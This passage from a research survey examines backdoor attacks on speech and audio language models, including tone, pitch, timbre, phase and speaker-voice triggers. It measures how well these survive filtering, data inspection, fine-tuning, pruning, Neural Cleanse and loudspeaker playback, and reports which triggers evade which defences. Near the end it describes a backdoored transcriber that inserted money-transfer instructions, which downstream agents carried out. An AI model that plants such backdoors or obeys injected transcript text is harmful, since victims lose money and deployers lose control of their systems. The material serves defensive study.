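| None | 98.9% / 99.7% | 99.6% / 98.7% | 99.3% / 94.9% |
| Resample to 8 kHz | 10.3% / 91.8% | 10.0% / 78.4% | 55.6% / 96.7% |
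| Low-pass at 3.4 kHz | 13.6% / 98.9% | 13.4% / 96.8% | 94.1% / 98.2% |
| Small random phase changes | 98.9% / 99.7% | 99.6% / 98.7% | 99.2% / 94.9% |
| Random all-pass filter | 98.9% / 99.7% | 99.6% / 98.8% | 98.3% / 93.4% |

The attack still seems to succeed on the first two networks after low-pass filtering, which is odd because the filter removes the region where the delay is greatest. But after filtering, these networks also misidentify the speaker in about 86% of clean samples. If most of those errors go to the target speaker, the apparent success has little to do with the trigger. The paper doesn't report how often filtered clean speech receives the target label, so we can't tell.

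After the low-pass filter, RawNet3 still identifies 94% of clean speakers, so at most about 6% of clean clips could go to the target, compared with 98% of triggered ones. For this network, enough of the trigger must therefore survive the filter to keep the backdoor working. The delay is still about 2 ms at 3.4 kHz, and a real filter also lets through some sound above its cutoff.

Training on filtered speech would probably reduce the loss of clean accuracy. But if the poisoned clips went through the same filter, the network could learn whatever part of the trigger remained.

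Filtering also leaves a pitch trigger working most of the time. To estimate the effect of a perfect filter, Cai and colleagues left out the hidden high tone and kept the raised pitch. The attack's success rate fell from 95.8% to 65.0% with ten commands and from 96.6% to 70.6% with thirty. They didn't run this test on the timbre trigger, which has no separate sound to remove.

### Looking for the trigger

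Inspecting the training data doesn't reduce clean accuracy unless it leads someone to delete good recordings. An ultrasonic tone is obvious in the spectrogram of a poisoned clip, but few people would check 37,000 spectrograms one by one. Averaging the spectra within each class is quicker, and it works better with power than with decibel values. In the 30-command experiment, 80 poisoned clips would make up about 6% of the target class, assuming classes of equal size. If the tone is 50 dB above the floor of an otherwise empty band, it is still 38 dB above the floor after averaging power, but only 3 dB above after averaging decibel values. Plotting the loudest clip in each band would be safer still.

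Label counts might reveal GDBack, although an average spectrum would not. With 251 speakers, each has about 0.4% of the recordings on average, so relabelling 5% of the whole training set as one speaker makes that speaker roughly 13 times as common as the others. Anyone who counted clips per speaker would notice, so the attack would have to work with far fewer relabelled clips to avoid detection. The command attacks are harder to spot this way, because adding 1% to a class that already has 10% of the clips looks like ordinary variation.

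A person can also easily spot a single clip that says "up" but is labelled "off", and a trusted recogniser could check a whole collection for such mismatches. Clean-label attacks avoid this by keeping the labels correct, but that makes it harder for them to succeed. Cai and colleagues poisoned 9% of the samples in that setting and averaged 81% success with pitch triggers and 73% with timbre triggers.

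Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pmeta-TLA* that automatic quality scores can expose noisy or distorted clips, and that pitch trackers and speaker-recognition models may expose altered voices. GDBack would probably pass the quality check, since its average score from the quality predictor mentioned earlier was 4.03, against 4.08 for clean speech.

Another approach checks recordings when they arrive at the finished system. *STRIP-ViTA*, as *EmoBack* (2024) describes it, perturbs several copies of a recording. Enough perturbation should change the label of an ordinary clip, but a strong trigger tends to keep forcing the same label. *SpeechGuard* (2026) adapts this test to speech recognition and then tries to clean suspicious clips by masking parts of the spectrogram. The masking relies on sound being sparse, so that the trigger and the speech occupy mostly different cells of the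 spectrogram. That assumption is reasonable for a tone or a short noise, but a converted voice or a delay occupies the same cells as the words, so masking it would damage the speech.

Voice-activity detection, which discards stretches without speech, has a similar limit. It can remove a trigger that plays between words, but it can't separate a tone from speech that overlaps it, and it isn't designed to discard a voice with a changed pitch, timbre or phase. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which it mitigated attacks on Whisper that used environmental sounds, but gives no figures for the benefit or the drawbacks. The main drawback would be the loss of quiet or unusual speech that the detector misclassifies as background.

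### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data may erase the backdoor, but the results differ so much between models that fine-tuning can hardly be treated as a single defence.

| Trigger and model | Clean data used | Attack success before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch or timbre, ResNet-18 (Cai and colleagues) | 10% of the clean training clips | 96–98% | Still above 45% |
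| GDBack, ECAPA-TDNN (Xiong and colleagues) | 5% of the clean training clips | 95–99.7% | Almost unchanged after 50 epochs |
| Speaker's voice, Whisper-medium (Krčo and colleagues) | Unrelated parliamentary speech | 55% and 66% | 2.3% and 0% |
| Speaker's voice, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (Krčo and colleagues) | The same | 42% and 51% | 19% and 46% |

Fine-tuning hardly changed GDBack's clean accuracy on one dataset and improved it on the other. But if the trigger never appears in the clean clips used for fine-tuning, its link to the label causes no errors, so only incidental changes to the weights can weaken that link. Krčo and colleagues used a particular person's voice as the trigger. When they included correctly transcribed speech from that person in the fine-tuning data, the attack's success rate fell to zero in both models. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose such data. For triggers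 that come from a filter or an effect, training on audio altered by many random filters might work in the same way, but the GDBack study applied its random all-pass filters only at test time.

Pruning removes the neurons that clean recordings activate least, on the theory that these serve the backdoor. For the pitch and timbre triggers, attack success fell by about as much as clean accuracy did. GDBack behaved similarly, and mild pruning that preserved accuracy had only a limited effect on the attack. Both results suggest that the same neurons process the voice and the trigger. A backdoor triggered by a pure ultrasonic tone might be easier to prune, since the neurons that respond to the tone could be mostly inactive on clean speech, but Koffas and colleagues didn't test this.

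Another check, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a possible trigger for each label and flags any label whose trigger is unusually small. GDBack's target label scored 1.71, below the usual alarm threshold of 2, and several labels that were not targets scored as high or higher.

### From a loudspeaker to a microphone

Most of these success rates come from files fed directly into a model. In a room, a loudspeaker has to reproduce the trigger and a microphone has to capture it along with echoes and noise.

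The inaudible tone fared worst. Koffas and colleagues ran a small poisoned CNN on a phone and played the tone while people spoke commands. The tone controlled the model's output only in silence, because it was weaker than a normal voice. In silence, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time when the phone was within a metre of home-cinema speakers, but when a laptop played the tone, the success rate was high only with the phone right beside it. A voice-activity detector would discard the silent clips, which were the only ones on which this attack worked.

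At half a metre, the pitch trigger averaged 53% success and the timbre trigger averaged 80%. Cai and colleagues think their equipment captured high-pitched sound poorly, which would mostly affect the hidden tone.

GDBack held up better when Xiong and colleagues played 200 triggered utterances per model from a phone to a computer a metre away. The attack succeeded on 96.5%, 99.0% and 78.0% of them for the three networks. They don't report results for clean utterances played the same way. That control matters here too, because simulated echo with a reverberation time of 0.8 seconds cut clean accuracy to 40%. If replayed clean speech also tends to be classified as the target speaker, the trigger accounts for only part of the success.

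### Larger speech models and audio language models

The command classifiers above choose among ten or thirty words, and many are small enough to train from scratch. Newer work attacks pretrained models, often under a different threat model. Krčo and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the fine-tuning of a speech model, never alters the recordings it later receives, and uses the target person's ordinary voice as the trigger.

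For their main target, the planted transcript appeared in 90.2% of that person's clips with Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet, another speech recogniser. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, produced it in 77.4% and 92.4% of clips. For four other targets, Whisper's averages were only 50% to 68%. The language models were less selective than the speech recognisers. On one collection of clean speech, they produced the planted phrase for 26% and 19% of utterances from other people, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal this backdoor.

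A telephone filter that kept 300 to 3,400 Hz reduced the backdoor's success rate for Whisper's main target from 90.2% to 53.2%. Krčo and colleagues suggest that some of the voice cues lie outside that band. But the standard deviation over three training runs was 49 percentage points, so the filter must have nearly disabled the backdoor in at least one run and barely affected it in another. Three runs are too few to tell which outcome is typical. These models may have learned to recognise the same voice from different parts of the spectrum, just as the detectors trained with different random seeds relied on different bands.

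Disguising the voice before it reaches the model protected against the attack only when the attacker had not planned for it. One method, which shifts the resonances of the voice, reduced the attack's success rate to between 3% and 13% for two people and two models. When the attacker had included disguised speech in the fine-tuning data, the success rate was 74% to 99%.

Backdoors can also do more harm than triggering a wrong command. In a sandboxed test, a compromised speech model altered the target's transcripts by adding an instruction to transfer money, and language-model agents that read them often carried it out.

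Other attacks on large models still use added sounds. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) plants acoustic triggers in audio language models, including noise and changes in speaking speed. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, put the backdoor in the pretrained model itself, with triggers such as a background siren. Their attack aims to make performance collapse rather than to force a chosen label, so its results aren't comparable with the success rates above. The backdoor survived fine-tuning for nine tasks, so a developer could inherit it without handling a poisoned recording. That developer can't inspect the original training data, and cutting unused bands wouldn't help either, because a siren shares its frequencies with speech.
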